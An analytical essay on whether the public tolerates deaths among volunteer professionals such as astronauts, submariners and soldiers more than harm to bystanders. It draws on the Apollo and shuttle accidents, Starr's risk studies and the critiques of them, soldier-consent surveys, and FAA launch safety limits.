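# Deaths of volunteer professionals and harm to the public: does the kind of victim decide whether a program survives an accident?

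## What does it mean to say that a program absorbed deaths because the victims had accepted the risk?

Crewed spaceflight, submarine services and military aviation have all continued after accidents that killed their own crews. Three American astronauts died on 27 January 1967, when fire broke out in the Apollo 1 spacecraft during a test on the launch pad. Two and a half years later NASA, the US space agency, landed a crew on the Moon. The space shuttles Challenger and Columbia broke up in 1986 and 2003, each with seven people aboard, and both times the remaining shuttles returned to flight. One common explanation is that the dead had accepted the risk by choosing and training for a dangerous job, so the public mourned them and let the work continue. This is the consent explanation. If it is right, a program that has survived the deaths of its own people might not survive killing people who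 had no part in it. This matters for newer technologies, including artificial intelligence, whose accidents may mostly harm outsiders.

People close to the accidents have made this argument themselves. Before he died in Apollo 1, its commander, Gus Grissom, said "if we die, we want people to accept it", and hoped that an accident would not delay the program. NASA's biographies of the crew reprint the remark from a 1969 Associated Press book. Just after the Challenger accident, a commentator in the Los Angeles Times article *Shuttle Record Had Made It Look Safe* guessed that the astronauts would have thought it mad to end the program because of their deaths, and pointed out that skyscraper builders expect some deaths and keep building. Rick Hauck, who commanded the first shuttle flight after Challenger, wrote in *Is It Worth the Risk?* after the loss of Columbia that taxpayers should have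 a vote on the money, but that the risk to life was a matter for astronauts and their families, who have "made their choice".

The nearest thing to an official statement is in *Health Standards for Long Duration and Exploration Spaceflight* (2014) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. It observes that society tolerates high levels of risk to firefighters, police officers, soldiers and volunteers in biomedical research. The broader idea behind this is that people put up with more danger when they choose it, which Starr tried to express as a ratio in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*.

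None of this shows that any program survived because the victims had consented. Grissom and Hauck were talking about what ought to happen, and both had a stake in the answer. Although the crews had volunteered, the congressman Joe Barton still wanted to scrap the shuttle orbiter after Columbia because he thought nobody could make it safe enough, as the news site SpaceRef reported. Foust, in *Weighing the risks of human spaceflight*, quotes him calling the accident rate "simply not acceptable" and adding that Americans would never stand for it in commercial aviation. The consent explanation depends on people not holding the shuttle to the standard of an airliner, whose passengers are customers, but Barton did. Most of the public seems to have disagreed with him, since 68% of respondents to a Zogby poll that Foust cites thought crewed spaceflight was worth it. The poll doesn't show whether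 they thought so because the crews had volunteered.

### Three predictions

To test the explanation one has to say what would count against it. It yields three predictions:

1. Crew deaths bring pauses but seldom the end of the program.
2. Harm to bystanders in the same program brings a harsher response.
3. The difference remains when the two accidents kill similar numbers.

A program's survival after crew deaths is weak evidence that the crew's consent saved it, because almost any account of why governments keep expensive programs also predicts survival. The well-known cases are also a biased sample. Apollo and the shuttle are famous partly because they lasted, and less would have been written about a small project that ended after killing its test pilot. Comparing crew deaths with harm to bystanders is a better test. If a program hurts outsiders and then goes through the same inquiry, pause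 and return to work as when it lost a crew, consent did not determine whether it survived.

The condition about similar numbers helps separate the effect of who died from the effect of how many died. Perrow's sociological study of high-risk technologies, *Normal Accidents* (1984), sorted victims into operators, users such as a ship's passengers, innocent bystanders, and fetuses and future generations. Along that series, he wrote, the number of people involved rises geometrically, pay for the risk falls, and the risks become less well known. An accident that reaches bystanders will therefore often reach more people, and a harsh response may be a response to the number of deaths. Perrow's argument for abandoning nuclear power rested on both who the victims would be and how many there could be. He left operators out of his assessment, and for passengers he set the threshold for a catastrophe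 at a little over 100 deaths.

### Crews, users and bystanders

A volunteer professional is someone killed by a danger of the job they chose and trained for, such as an astronaut, a submariner or a test pilot. A user is someone who chose a product or service but is neither paid nor trained to face its dangers, such as a car driver or a paying passenger. A bystander neither worked in the activity nor chose to use it.

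Regulators and economists often speak of first, second and third parties instead, but they number them differently. Perrow classes passengers as second parties, while Resources' *Taking Risks on the Space Frontier* counts everyone who travels to space as a first party, including tourists. The British aviation regulator, the CAA, rates harm to first and second parties together and harm to third parties separately in its *General Aviation Policy Framework Appendix A*. They agree, though, that outsiders are a separate group. For commercial space launches, the US Code of Federal Regulations defines a third party as anyone other than the government and companies involved, their customers, the crew, the space flight participants and government astronauts. Its section *Crew qualifications and training* requires crew members to train so that the vehicle "will not harm the public", which makes protecting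 bystanders part of these professionals' job.

Victims in the same group can differ in how well they consented. The National Academies list three conditions for valid consent: the person is competent, decides free of undue pressure, and understands the risks well enough. Even professionals may not meet the last condition. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated Challenger, found in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ran from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. An astronaut who believed the managers' estimate would have consented to a risk a thousand times smaller than the one the engineers estimated. Public reactions, however, probably depend more on what people believe about the victims' choice than on what the victims knew. Vice's *Redetermining Astronauts*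 suggests that the astronauts' military background has shaped that belief, which is plausible but rests on impression.

Some victims fit none of these groups neatly.

- Conscripts have the training and the danger of a professional but never chose the job. Hauck writes that intelligent people leave such work when the risk outgrows the reward, and tells a Navy legend about a pilot who landed on a carrier one black night and at once handed in his wings. A conscript has no such exit, and so belongs outside all three groups.
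- Spectators with tickets to an air show are users, since they chose to come, though most of them came to watch a danger and not to share it. A motorist on the road beside the airfield is a bystander.
- Christa McAuliffe, the teacher who died aboard Challenger, was a user by occupation, although she had trained for the flight. Feynman complained that NASA's optimism encouraged ordinary citizens to fly as if on an airliner, but he also thought her closer to an awareness of the true risk than NASA's managers implied. On a commercial vehicle today she would probably be a "spaceflight participant", the category that the Congressional Research Service's *Who Is an Astronaut?* (2025) traces to a law of 2004. Under the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006), the operator must warn such a person that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.
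- Research volunteers agree to the risk itself, which puts them near the professionals, but they have no training for it. Neuroskeptic, in *Martyrs to Science?*, summarizes the historian Susan Lederer's finding that volunteers' deaths caused little outrage in the 1950s; one of her cases is an 18-year-old student. The groups can even overlap in one person, since astronauts, as the National Academies note, often serve as research volunteers too.

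### Pause, restriction, termination

"The program survived" can describe very different outcomes. The program may have been paused, as the shuttles were for 32 months after Challenger, or given a lasting restriction, such as a minimum height for training flights. A termination may end a program, meaning a whole technology effort such as a country's submarine force or a company's self-driving project, or only an activity, meaning one use or practice within the program. The United States ended airborne nuclear alert, the practice of keeping bombers aloft with nuclear weapons on board, but kept the bombers. That is a survival if one counts programs and a termination if one counts activities, so the same history can seem to support the consent explanation or to refute it.

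A program's end should also be blamed on an accident only if there is evidence linking the two. Apollo's should not be, because the program recovered from the 1967 fire and the near-disaster of Apollo 13. SpaceRef attributes its eventual cancellation to the budget pressure of the Vietnam War and perhaps to public boredom.

### Other reasons for a program to survive

Several other explanations fit the same record and don't depend on the victims' choice. A government may need the program. A navy that carries its nuclear deterrent in submarines is unlikely to scrap them over one lost boat, whether the dead were crew or bystanders. The government may also have no substitute. Governments give up a dangerous machine more readily when another can do the work, and Barton's case against the shuttle was easier to make because he thought the proposed Orbital Space Plane would be safer. A government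 may also keep a program because it has already spent money on it, or cancel one that would have survived any accident because the budget is tight.

The number of dead could also explain why a program survives some accidents and not others, since a cockpit holds far fewer people than a town. Secrecy could too, because military crews tend to die at sea or on closed ranges, where the service controls both the site and the announcement. Bystanders die at home, among witnesses, so a harsher response to their deaths may only mean that more people heard about them.

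Victims also differ in their right to sue. On US commercial spacecraft, both crew and participants waive their claims against the government, according to the Congressional Research Service. A farmer under the flight path has signed no such waiver. A program might therefore take outsiders' deaths more seriously because they cost more in court, regardless of how anyone felt about consent. The effects of liability and consent are hard to separate here because a waiver is itself a form of consent.

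Continuing exposure to danger is the rival explanation most easily mistaken for consent. After a crew dies, most of the remaining danger may fall on people who can resign. After a crash in a village, the neighbors still live under the flight path and have reason to demand a change for their own sake, even if they consider these deaths no worse than a crew's. An accident can also reveal such a danger without harming the people exposed to it. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow recounts that in 1971 a B-52 bomber crashed about two miles from a nuclear power plant in Michigan while heading straight for it. The plant was some twenty seconds' flying time away. If exposure drives the response, such a crash should bring restrictions even when nobody on the ground is hurt.

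### Comparing accidents within one program

Comparing a lost submarine with a leaking chemical plant reveals little about the effect of consent, because almost everything else differs too. A within-program comparison contrasts the response to crew deaths with the response to bystander harm in the same program. The need for the program, its cost, the available substitutes and its secrecy are then roughly equal, at least if the accidents happened close together in time.

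Two accidents in the same program often differ in more than the kind of victim. Attitudes change over decades, as the muted reaction to research deaths in the 1950s suggests. The later accident also adds to an existing record. Barton's complaint after Columbia counted all 14 shuttle dead, including Challenger's. A harsh response to a second accident may be partly due to its being the second, so cases in which bystanders died first are especially useful. The accidents can also happen in different countries, and aircraft based abroad may kill citizens of the host state, whose government has its own reasons to object. One accident may have happened in front of cameras and the other in fog. A program close to obsolescence is also easy to give up, regardless of who died in the latest accident.

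Comparing even a well-matched pair of accidents cannot separate the effect of consent from two rival explanations, because both also vary with the kind of victim. Bystanders can usually sue where crews cannot, and the bystanders' neighbors usually remain in danger.

Suppose an air force trains at low level over hill country. In spring, a control fault sends a bomber into a ridge and kills its crew of four volunteers. That autumn, the same fault occurs in another bomber, but the crew eject and the empty aircraft falls on a village, killing four people. Newspapers report both crashes fully, but only the villagers' families can sue.

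| Explanation | After the crew's deaths | After the villagers' deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A pause and a repair, then low flying resumes | Harsher: a lasting restriction, or an end to low flying |
| Strategic value | The bombers keep flying | The same |
| Secrecy | An ordinary inquiry, since the press knows everything | The same |
| Number of dead | A response in proportion to four deaths | The same |
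| Substitutes | Low flying resumes if nothing else trains crews as well | The same, unless the flights can move to empty land |
| Cost | One aircraft and one repair bill | The same, before any compensation |
| Who can sue | Mild | Harsher |
| Public exposure | Mild, unless people notice that the village lay on the route | Harsher until the route moves |

If the air force responded identically to both crashes, that would count against the consent explanation. A harsher response to the autumn crash would favor consent over strategic value and the number of dead, but liability and exposure would explain it equally well. Another possible explanation, suggested by the row on substitutes, is that the air force restricts its flights after the second crash because a restriction can prevent more deaths of that kind. Moving the route is an easy way to protect villagers but does nothing for crews.

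Changing the details of the crashes helps to separate these explanations. If the first bomber had carried four conscripts who were also unable to sue, consent would predict a harsher response to the ridge crash than if the crew had been volunteers, while liability and exposure would predict no change. If the air force moved its training to an uninhabited moor within a week of the village crash and the demand for a ban then died away, the villagers' continuing danger had probably contributed more to that demand than anger that the dead had never agreed to the risk.

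## Do people accept more deaths among those who chose the danger?

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to measure how much choosing a danger affects the number of deaths people accept, which would help in judging the consent explanation. He reasoned that a society adjusts its technologies by trial and error until the benefits seem worth the deaths, so he could infer what the public had in effect accepted from old accident statistics, without asking people their opinions. Researchers call this the method of revealed preferences.

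### Starr's factor of 1,000

Starr first sorted activities into voluntary ones, such as skiing or hunting, which people take up or drop on their own judgment, and involuntary ones, in which somebody else largely sets the level of danger.

He then expressed the danger of each activity as deaths per person-hour of exposure, so that a weekend's hunting could be compared with a year's electricity supply. If 1,000 people each spend 100 hours a year on a sport and one of them dies, the rate is one death per 100,000 person-hours. He estimated the benefit in dollars a year for each person involved, using what participants spent on a voluntary activity or what an involuntary one added to people's income.

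Finally, Starr plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic scales and drew one line through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones. The voluntary line was about 1,000 times higher at the same benefit, so he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks greater than involuntary ones by roughly that factor.

He also concluded from the same data that accepted risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so that people would tolerate eight times the danger for twice the gain. He concluded too that people seemed to judge other dangers against the death rate from disease. In a country where one person in a hundred dies of disease each year, that rate is about one death per million person-hours.

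Starr attached caveats to these figures, but many people who cited him left the caveats out. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) complained that others were treating the figures almost as laws of human behavior. They went back to Starr's data to see whether they could reproduce the figures. Their work was part of a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and IIASA, an international research institute.

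Otway and Cohen began with miners, the group in the analysis most like volunteer professionals. Starr had found that miners' accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their hourly wage. Otway and Cohen objected that most of a miner's wage pays for ordinary work and would be earned in a safe job too. When they subtracted $2.00 an hour for basic services, the relationship became nearly linear. Large coal mines also tended to pay more than small ones while having fewer accidents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that miners' wages compensate them for danger.

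The two lines behind the factor of 1,000 did no better. A computer fit to the voluntary activities gave an exponent of 1.8, where Starr had 3. The involuntary line had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no benefit to assign to floods and storms. Without that point, the exponent was about 6. Lines with such different slopes cross, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit. With exponents of 6 and 1.8, doubling the benefit changes the ratio about eighteenfold, and where the lines cross, the accepted risk is the same for voluntary and involuntary activities. Otway and Cohen did not claim that their own exponents were better, since three or four points cannot support any curve.

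The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen showed that using the recorded output of the utility industries instead would give about $100. If accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the expected risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the whole gap Starr found.

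The ratio is also hard to apply to crews and the public because, even if it were sound, it would mostly compare people with dangerous hobbies to people using cars, airlines and electricity. Besides natural hazards, the involuntary line covered motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Drivers and airline passengers are users, and so are most people who die from electricity at home. Starr counted every death associated in any way with generating power, which presumably includes some workers. The road deaths include pedestrians, who are bystanders, but he did not separate them out. The voluntary line covered people with dangerous pastimes, hardly any of whom were paid or trained to face the danger.

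Only the direction of the effect still holds. Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger seem to play an important part in whether people accept it. But they called any numerical ratio drawn from these data speculative, which still seems right.

### Choice, dread and catastrophe

Accident records do not show how dangerous people thought an activity was or whether they were content with it. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death. Everyone then judged whether each activity should be safer and rated it on nine characteristics, including how voluntary the risk was, how much dread it aroused, and whether it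 killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

Respondents wanted the activity made safer in half of all judgments, which undermined Starr's assumption that existing death rates reflect a trade-off the public has accepted. The answers gave somewhat more support to his idea that people tolerate more risk when the benefits are greater, since the level of risk respondents called acceptable rose modestly with perceived benefit (correlations of 0.31 and 0.42 in the two groups).

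Whether an activity was voluntary had little to do with how risky people thought it was. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated an earlier survey, reports a correlation of only 0.08 between voluntariness and perceived risk, compared with 0.64 for dread.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's 1980 study, *Facts and Fears*, was not designed to test Starr's hypothesis, but its data bore on it, according to a 2009 online summary of the same name. People tend to demand stricter standards for involuntary hazards, but those hazards also tend to be ones that could kill many people at once. The demand might come from the potential for catastrophe rather than the lack of choice. If so, people would be as strict about a voluntary activity that could kill thousands, and relaxed about an imposed one that kills people one at a time. The acceptable level of risk was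 also more closely related to perceived benefit than to voluntariness.

This complicates the comparison between crews and bystanders, just as the number of dead does. A nuclear accident frightens people both because they never agreed to live beside a reactor and because it could kill a whole town. A crash that kills one farmer raises only the first concern. If Slovic and his colleagues were right, the farmer's death would provoke a milder response than the consent explanation predicts.

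Gregory and Mendelsohn later ran regressions on data that the same group had collected. Ratings of risk rose with expected deaths, effects on future generations, immediacy and catastrophic potential. They did not single out voluntariness. Ratings of risk also depended partly on the benefits people saw for individuals, even though such ratings are supposed to leave benefits aside. For example, respondents may rate skiing as safer partly because they think it is fun.

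At first sight, the newer survey suggests the opposite. Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013 and kept the 75 who were apparently reading the instructions. The ranking of the 30 activities by risk had changed little in 35 years (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.83), but this time voluntariness did predict perceived risk. With the other eight characteristics held constant, each step toward "involuntary" on a seven-point scale was associated with an extra 10.2 points of perceived risk. The activities' average risk scores ranged from 17 to 77. Dread and catastrophic potential added about 3 and 2 points per step, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

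That looks like a victory for choice over catastrophe, but nine overlapping characteristics are a lot to separate with 30 activities.

Voluntariness and controllability, for instance, correlated at −0.80, so the regression had few cases in which one varied without the other. In the same regression, perceived risk rose by 14.7 points with each step toward controllability, the reverse of what most theories of risk perception predict. Without the adjustment, the effect of choice disappears. The five activities that respondents rated most involuntary, led by nuclear power and pesticides, had an average perceived risk of 38, as did the five most voluntary, which included smoking and mountain climbing.

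Fox-Glassman and Weber also found that whether a danger is imposed and how much people dread it had become more closely connected. They used factor analysis, which groups characteristics whose ratings rise and fall together. Voluntariness had almost no connection in 1978 with the factor that contained severity and dread (a loading of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match), but in 2013 the loading was 0.65. Respondents who see imposed dangers as dreadful cannot easily tell a researcher which quality bothers them.

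### How voluntary is a dangerous job?

A few of the 30 activities involve volunteer professionals, and their ratings fit the consent explanation poorly. The table's last column gives the factor by which respondents thought an activity's risk should fall. The first figure comes from people who had just rated risks and the second from people who had just rated benefits. A figure below 1 means that respondents would accept a higher risk.

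| Activity | How involuntary (1 to 7) | Perceived risk | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 1.61 | 42 | 2.3 / 3.6 |
| Fire fighting | 2.73 | 56 | 1.4 / 1.6 |
| Police work | 2.84 | 54 | 12.4 / 14.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 34 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.04 | 50 | 7.9 / 4.7 |
| Large construction | 3.38 | 38 | 2.7 / 1.5 |
| X-rays | 3.86 | 20 | 0.8 / 1.1 |
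| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 64 | 2.5 / 2.7 |

Respondents thought fire fighting and police work were about as voluntary as taking a commercial flight, and much less voluntary than climbing a mountain. They rated construction work as even less voluntary. They also wanted police work made 12 to 15 times safer, the largest improvement they asked for in any of the 30 activities, and nuclear power made about 2.5 times safer. If people simply discounted the deaths of those who had chosen a dangerous job, the improvement they wanted for police work should have been among the smallest.

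The figures for fire fighting fit the consent explanation better. Respondents considered it one of the most dangerous activities but asked for only a modest improvement in safety. The difference between the two professions may be noise, since the groups had only 33 and 42 members and one of them also gave skiing a strangely high figure. It may also arise because police work can kill suspects and passers-by as well as officers, and respondents who wanted it safer may have had them in mind. Respondents were told to choose a rating near the middle of the scale when some of the risks were voluntary and some were not, so a middling score for police work doesn't necessarily mean that officers only partly choose their own risks.

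The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains such ratings differently. In *A Note on "Voluntary" Versus "Involuntary" Risks* (1997), he argues that no sharp line separates voluntary from involuntary risks. People call a risk voluntary mostly when those who run it know about it and could avoid it without giving up much. A skier can avoid the risk by giving up a holiday, but a driver may have no other way to get to work. This helps explain how Starr could class driving as involuntary even though nobody forces people to drive.

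On this view, a dangerous profession becomes less voluntary as a career goes on. A student who decides against applying to the submarine service gives up little, but a petty officer with 15 years' service and a family to support would lose a pension, a trade and most of his friends if he left. Once the boat has sailed, he cannot leave at all. Some bystanders also have more choice than they seem to. For example, someone who bought a cheap house under a flight path may have known that its location made it cheap.

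If Sunstein is right, public concern after an accident depends on how hard it would have been for the victims to avoid the danger, not on which of the three groups they belonged to. A test pilot who could have turned down a flight without penalty would attract the least concern. A sailor who could not have left the boat might attract nearly as much concern as a villager. The consent explanation would treat the pilot and the sailor alike, because it counts both as volunteers.

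### Soldiers who want to go

Surveys about soldiers allow a closer test, because researchers can change what respondents believe about a soldier's choice while keeping the mission the same. Starr's method could not isolate choice in this way. He included the Vietnam War on his scale and found that its risk to society as a whole was close to the risk from disease, but that figure combines men who volunteered with men who were drafted.

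The political scientists Krebs, Ralston and Rapport studied this question in 2021 with surveys and experiments in the United States. Respondents assumed that soldiers who said they had enlisted out of patriotism or duty went to war willingly, and that those who said they had enlisted for the pay went because their contract and military discipline left them no alternative. People who thought the soldiers favored their own deployment were more likely to favor it too.

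This notion of consent is more demanding than the one in the consent explanation. Every soldier in a volunteer army has signed up, including the one who needed the money, but respondents seem to have also cared whether a soldier wanted to go on the particular mission. Astronauts would meet that standard, since they compete for years to be assigned a flight. A sailor who joined the navy to pay for college might not, even if his service was legally just as voluntary.

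*Do Soldiers Get a Say?* (Krebs, Ralston, Balzacq and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to four democracies, surveying 1,089 people in France, 1,624 in Israel, 2,448 in the United Kingdom and 2,451 in the United States. Respondents in France, the United Kingdom and the United States read a news story about a planned operation to defend "Martesia", an invented state under attack. The story included an interview with a soldier waiting to deploy, who gave one of four randomly assigned reasons for enlisting: pay, desperation, patriotism or civic duty. A control group read only about the operation. Israelis read instead about an officer and a raid into Lebanon, because most enlisted soldiers in Israel are conscripts and the Martesia story would have seemed unrealistic.

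The soldier's motive affected whether people thought he approved of the mission. In the United States, 32% of those who read about a patriotic or dutiful soldier thought it very likely that he approved, compared with 13% of those who read about a soldier with a material motive. In Israel the figures were 42% and 20%. Respondents who thought his approval very likely also supported the mission more than those who thought it very unlikely, by 0.80 to 1.48 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the country, after adjustment for ideology, hawkishness and other traits. This difference was generally larger than the difference associated with any of those traits.

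These differences are correlations, however. Krebs and colleagues assigned the soldier's motive at random, but they could only measure what respondents then believed about his wishes. The stories had a fairly small effect on support. Some respondents may have liked the mission and then assumed that the soldier did too. The researchers doubt that this explains much, because the randomly assigned motive also affected beliefs about the soldier, but they do not rule it out.

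Even if willingness does raise support, sympathy with the soldier's choice is only one possible reason. Respondents also expected willing soldiers to fight better. In the three countries where the researchers asked about this, this expectation accounted for 30% to 36% of the link between the soldier's approval and the respondent's. Consent may explain some of the rest, but so may anything else the surveys did not measure.

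To test the role of consent more directly, the researchers examined whether empathetic people responded more strongly to the soldier's motives, as they should if they were putting themselves in his place. They had suitable questions only in France and Britain. In Britain, people who scored high on concern for others were less supportive of the mission when the soldier had enlisted for material reasons, but those who scored high on perspective-taking showed no significant difference. In France, neither measure had a significant effect on support until the researchers excluded respondents who had failed a comprehension check. There is some evidence that consent matters, but it is inconsistent and weaker than the evidence that people care about performance.

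The performance finding may have a parallel in spaceflight and test flying. The public may support a mission with an eager crew because eager crews seem competent. If so, an accident that makes the crew or the organization look incompetent might weaken that support, however willing the dead had been.

### Volunteers are also strangers

Comparing volunteer armies with conscript ones might seem a more natural test. Scholars of the military have long held that Western publics became more willing to use force once mass conscription ended, and some experiments support them. According to the consent explanation, this is because people mind less about sending soldiers who agreed to go.

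But a draft also spreads the danger over the whole population, so almost anyone might lose a son or a neighbor. Professional forces are smaller and recruit from particular regions and classes, so fewer voters know anyone who serves. Krebs and colleagues cite an analysis of American data from the late 1990s, which found that people with social ties to military personnel were more sensitive to casualties than others. The public may therefore tolerate volunteers' deaths because few people know a volunteer, regardless of what it thinks of their choice to serve.

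Astronauts and submariners are even fewer, and even more distant from most of the public. Almost nobody lost a relative on Challenger. Comparing the periods before and after conscription ended cannot separate the effect of this distance from the effect of consent. The same problem applies to continuing exposure to danger.

Since the end of the draft, deaths among Western volunteer soldiers have still caused more political trouble than one would expect if soldiering had become just another job that people take for the pay, knowing the dangers. Krebs, Ralston and Rapport's explanation is that recruiting with wages and college money gives the public reason to suspect that some soldiers would rather not be there. If they are right, a volunteer force can make service seem less voluntary even though it is voluntary by law.

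Other research on casualties suggests that the purpose matters at least as much as whether the victims chose the danger. People tolerate higher losses when they think vital interests are at stake, and when they believe the losses are necessary and likely to bring victory. A space agency that can promise a successful next flight may therefore keep public support for reasons unrelated to the crew's choice, much as a government can while it seems to be winning a war.

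### Sparing soldiers, risking foreign civilians

In war, governments often choose whether their own soldiers or foreign civilians bear a danger. For example, they can send infantry into a town or shell it from a distance. If people more easily tolerate deaths among those who accepted the risk, we would expect the public to prefer sending the infantry, because soldiers, unlike the town's residents, volunteered.

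Surveys mostly show that people accept fewer deaths among those who chose the danger. People particularly favor missiles, drones and naval bombardment, which Krebs and colleagues describe as shifting an operation's human toll onto its target. *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021), by Janina Dill and Livia Schubiger, describes an experiment with 3,000 respondents in the United States that compared support for practical aims in war with support for moral principles and international law. Respondents gave more weight to sparing American troops than to the moral and legal demands.

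In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to weigh American soldiers' lives against Iranian civilians' in an imagined war with Iran. Continuing a ground invasion would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, while a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war but kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% preferred the strike, which would kill five civilians for each soldier saved. When the strike would kill two million civilians, or a hundred for each soldier saved, about 48% still preferred it.

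Consent can raise public support for sending soldiers into danger, even though the same public puts those soldiers ahead of foreigners who never consented. The two findings are compatible because respondents make a different comparison in each. In the first, they compare a willing soldier with a reluctant one from the same country, and in the second, they compare a compatriot with a foreigner, usually a citizen of an enemy state. Nationality appears to count for more than consent when the two conflict.

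Loyalty to one's own side complicates comparisons between accidents in the same program. It should favor neither group when the crew and bystanders are fellow citizens, but it favors the crew when the crash happens abroad. A mild response at home to a crash that harmed foreign bystanders would therefore be poor evidence that people don't care whether victims consented to the risk.

### From war to accidents

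Attitudes to war are an imperfect guide to attitudes to accidents. Soldiers help win wars, so a respondent who chooses to spare them may be thinking about victory as well as loyalty. People may also blame enemy civilians for their government's actions, but they have no such reason to blame villagers living under a flight path. Civilian deaths in war are a known consequence of a plan, whereas the operator of an aircraft that falls on a house didn't intend to kill anyone.

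The timing also differs, because Krebs and colleagues asked whether people would support a mission before it began. Their stories left out its likely costs, and no soldier in them died. People may be readier to approve a mission when the soldiers are willing, yet no more forgiving of it when one of them dies. They might even be less forgiving, since a soldier who went gladly out of patriotism is easier to mourn than one who went for the money.

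The soldier studies show that people notice whether someone wanted to face a danger, and that this can shift their opinion by about a point on a seven-point scale. That effect looks much smaller than a factor of 1,000, but the two figures measure different things. The finding is also limited to soldiers, because none of the experiments compared a soldier's death with the death of a bystander from the same country.

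An experiment closer to the question would vary only who died in a crash and whether anyone on the ground remained in danger. Respondents would have to say whether the flights should resume, resume with new limits, or stop, not just how sad or angry the crash made them.

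## How much more risk do safety rules allow for crews than for the public?

Anyone who licenses a rocket has to set a numerical limit on risk. Many safety regulators set a lower limit for the public than for workers. These limits are more direct evidence of what institutions accept than Starr's accident statistics, because regulators chose them deliberately. It is harder to establish whether they chose them because workers consent to the risk.

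### Limits for the public

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. The eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, from the online edition of the federal regulations, contains two main limits:

- Individual risk: no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in a launch.
- Collective risk: the expected number of casualties among the whole public may not exceed 0.0001 per launch. A rocket exactly at this limit would cause one casualty, on average, in 10,000 launches.

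A casualty here means a serious injury or a death.

The individual limit protects the people who live nearest the launch pad, while the collective limit matters more when the flight path crosses a city. If a million residents each have a one-in-a-billion chance of injury, each person's risk is a thousandth of the individual limit. But the expected number of casualties is 0.001, ten times the collective limit, so the rocket is not allowed to fly. Both limits also apply separately to a re-entry from orbit.

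The FAA sets looser limits for people doing other work at or beside the launch site. It calls them neighboring operations personnel and counts them as members of the public, but it allows each of them a risk of 1 in 100,000, ten times the ordinary limit. Their collective limit, 0.0002, is only twice the ordinary one.

Operators must also guard against accidents that could injure several people at once. They can do this by ending the flight of a rocket that strays, or by showing that any foreseeable failure would cause no more than 0.001 casualties on average if it happened. This gives bystanders extra protection against catastrophe. Slovic and his colleagues suspected that the risk of catastrophe was part of what people dislike about involuntary hazards.

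The limits may change. On 9 November 2026 the FAA proposed three amendments to how operators demonstrate this protection against multiple casualties. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) mentions no change to the individual or collective limits, but the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* says the government also plans a major overhaul in 2027.

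The FAA has already loosened a separate protection for people in aircraft. Airline passengers are bystanders to a nearby rocket launch, because they chose only to take their flight. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris* (Head, 2026) reports that until June 2026 the agency let at most 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months cross the outer parts of the hazard areas around launches and re-entries. With that cap, the agency had 95% confidence that falling debris would cause no fatal accident in 80 years. If every crossing carries the same risk, that is about one fatal accident in ten million crossings.

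The FAA then removed the cap, though aircraft must still stay out of the most dangerous parts. Doubling the number of crossings would raise the chance of a fatal accident over 80 years from 5% to almost 10%. The agency made the change as launches became more frequent, which suggests that regulators may remove a limit protecting bystanders when it obstructs a growing industry.

### A signature instead of a limit

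The FAA sets no numerical limit on the risk to people on board a commercial spacecraft. Since 2004, Congress has barred the agency from regulating their safety, with few exceptions. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight*, the moratorium now expires on 1 January 2028. The FAA can still require life support and fire suppression, and an operator must complete a successful test flight before carrying participants.

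Otherwise, the law relies on informed consent. The operator must warn crew and participants that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, describe the known hazards, and explain that there may be unknown ones. It must also give them the safety record of its own vehicle and of every other vehicle that has carried people to space, answer their questions, and keep a signed form.

Participants can learn little about a new vehicle's risk from its flight record. A vehicle with a 1-in-8 chance of an accident on each flight would still complete its first 20 flights safely about 7% of the time. Participants may therefore be consenting to a risk that nobody can yet estimate well.

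The moratorium also had a reason other than consent. In a report to Congress, the FAA described its purpose as giving the industry a learning period without significant government oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* notes that the research organization RAND concluded in 2023 that this period should end. That same year, the FAA told Congress that it and the industry were ready for a new framework. Congress could still extend the moratorium. If it doesn't, the FAA may begin proposing rules in 2028, and binding limits would come later.

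The arrangement has not been tested much. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that one person had died on a commercial human spaceflight by May 2025, a crew member on a 2014 test flight of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo. No participant, government astronaut or member of the public had died.

### NASA's figures for its crews

When NASA astronauts fly to the International Space Station on a commercial spacecraft, the FAA is responsible for the public's safety and NASA for the crew's. NASA requires that the estimated chance of at least one crew member dying or suffering a permanently debilitating injury be no greater than 1 in 270 per mission.

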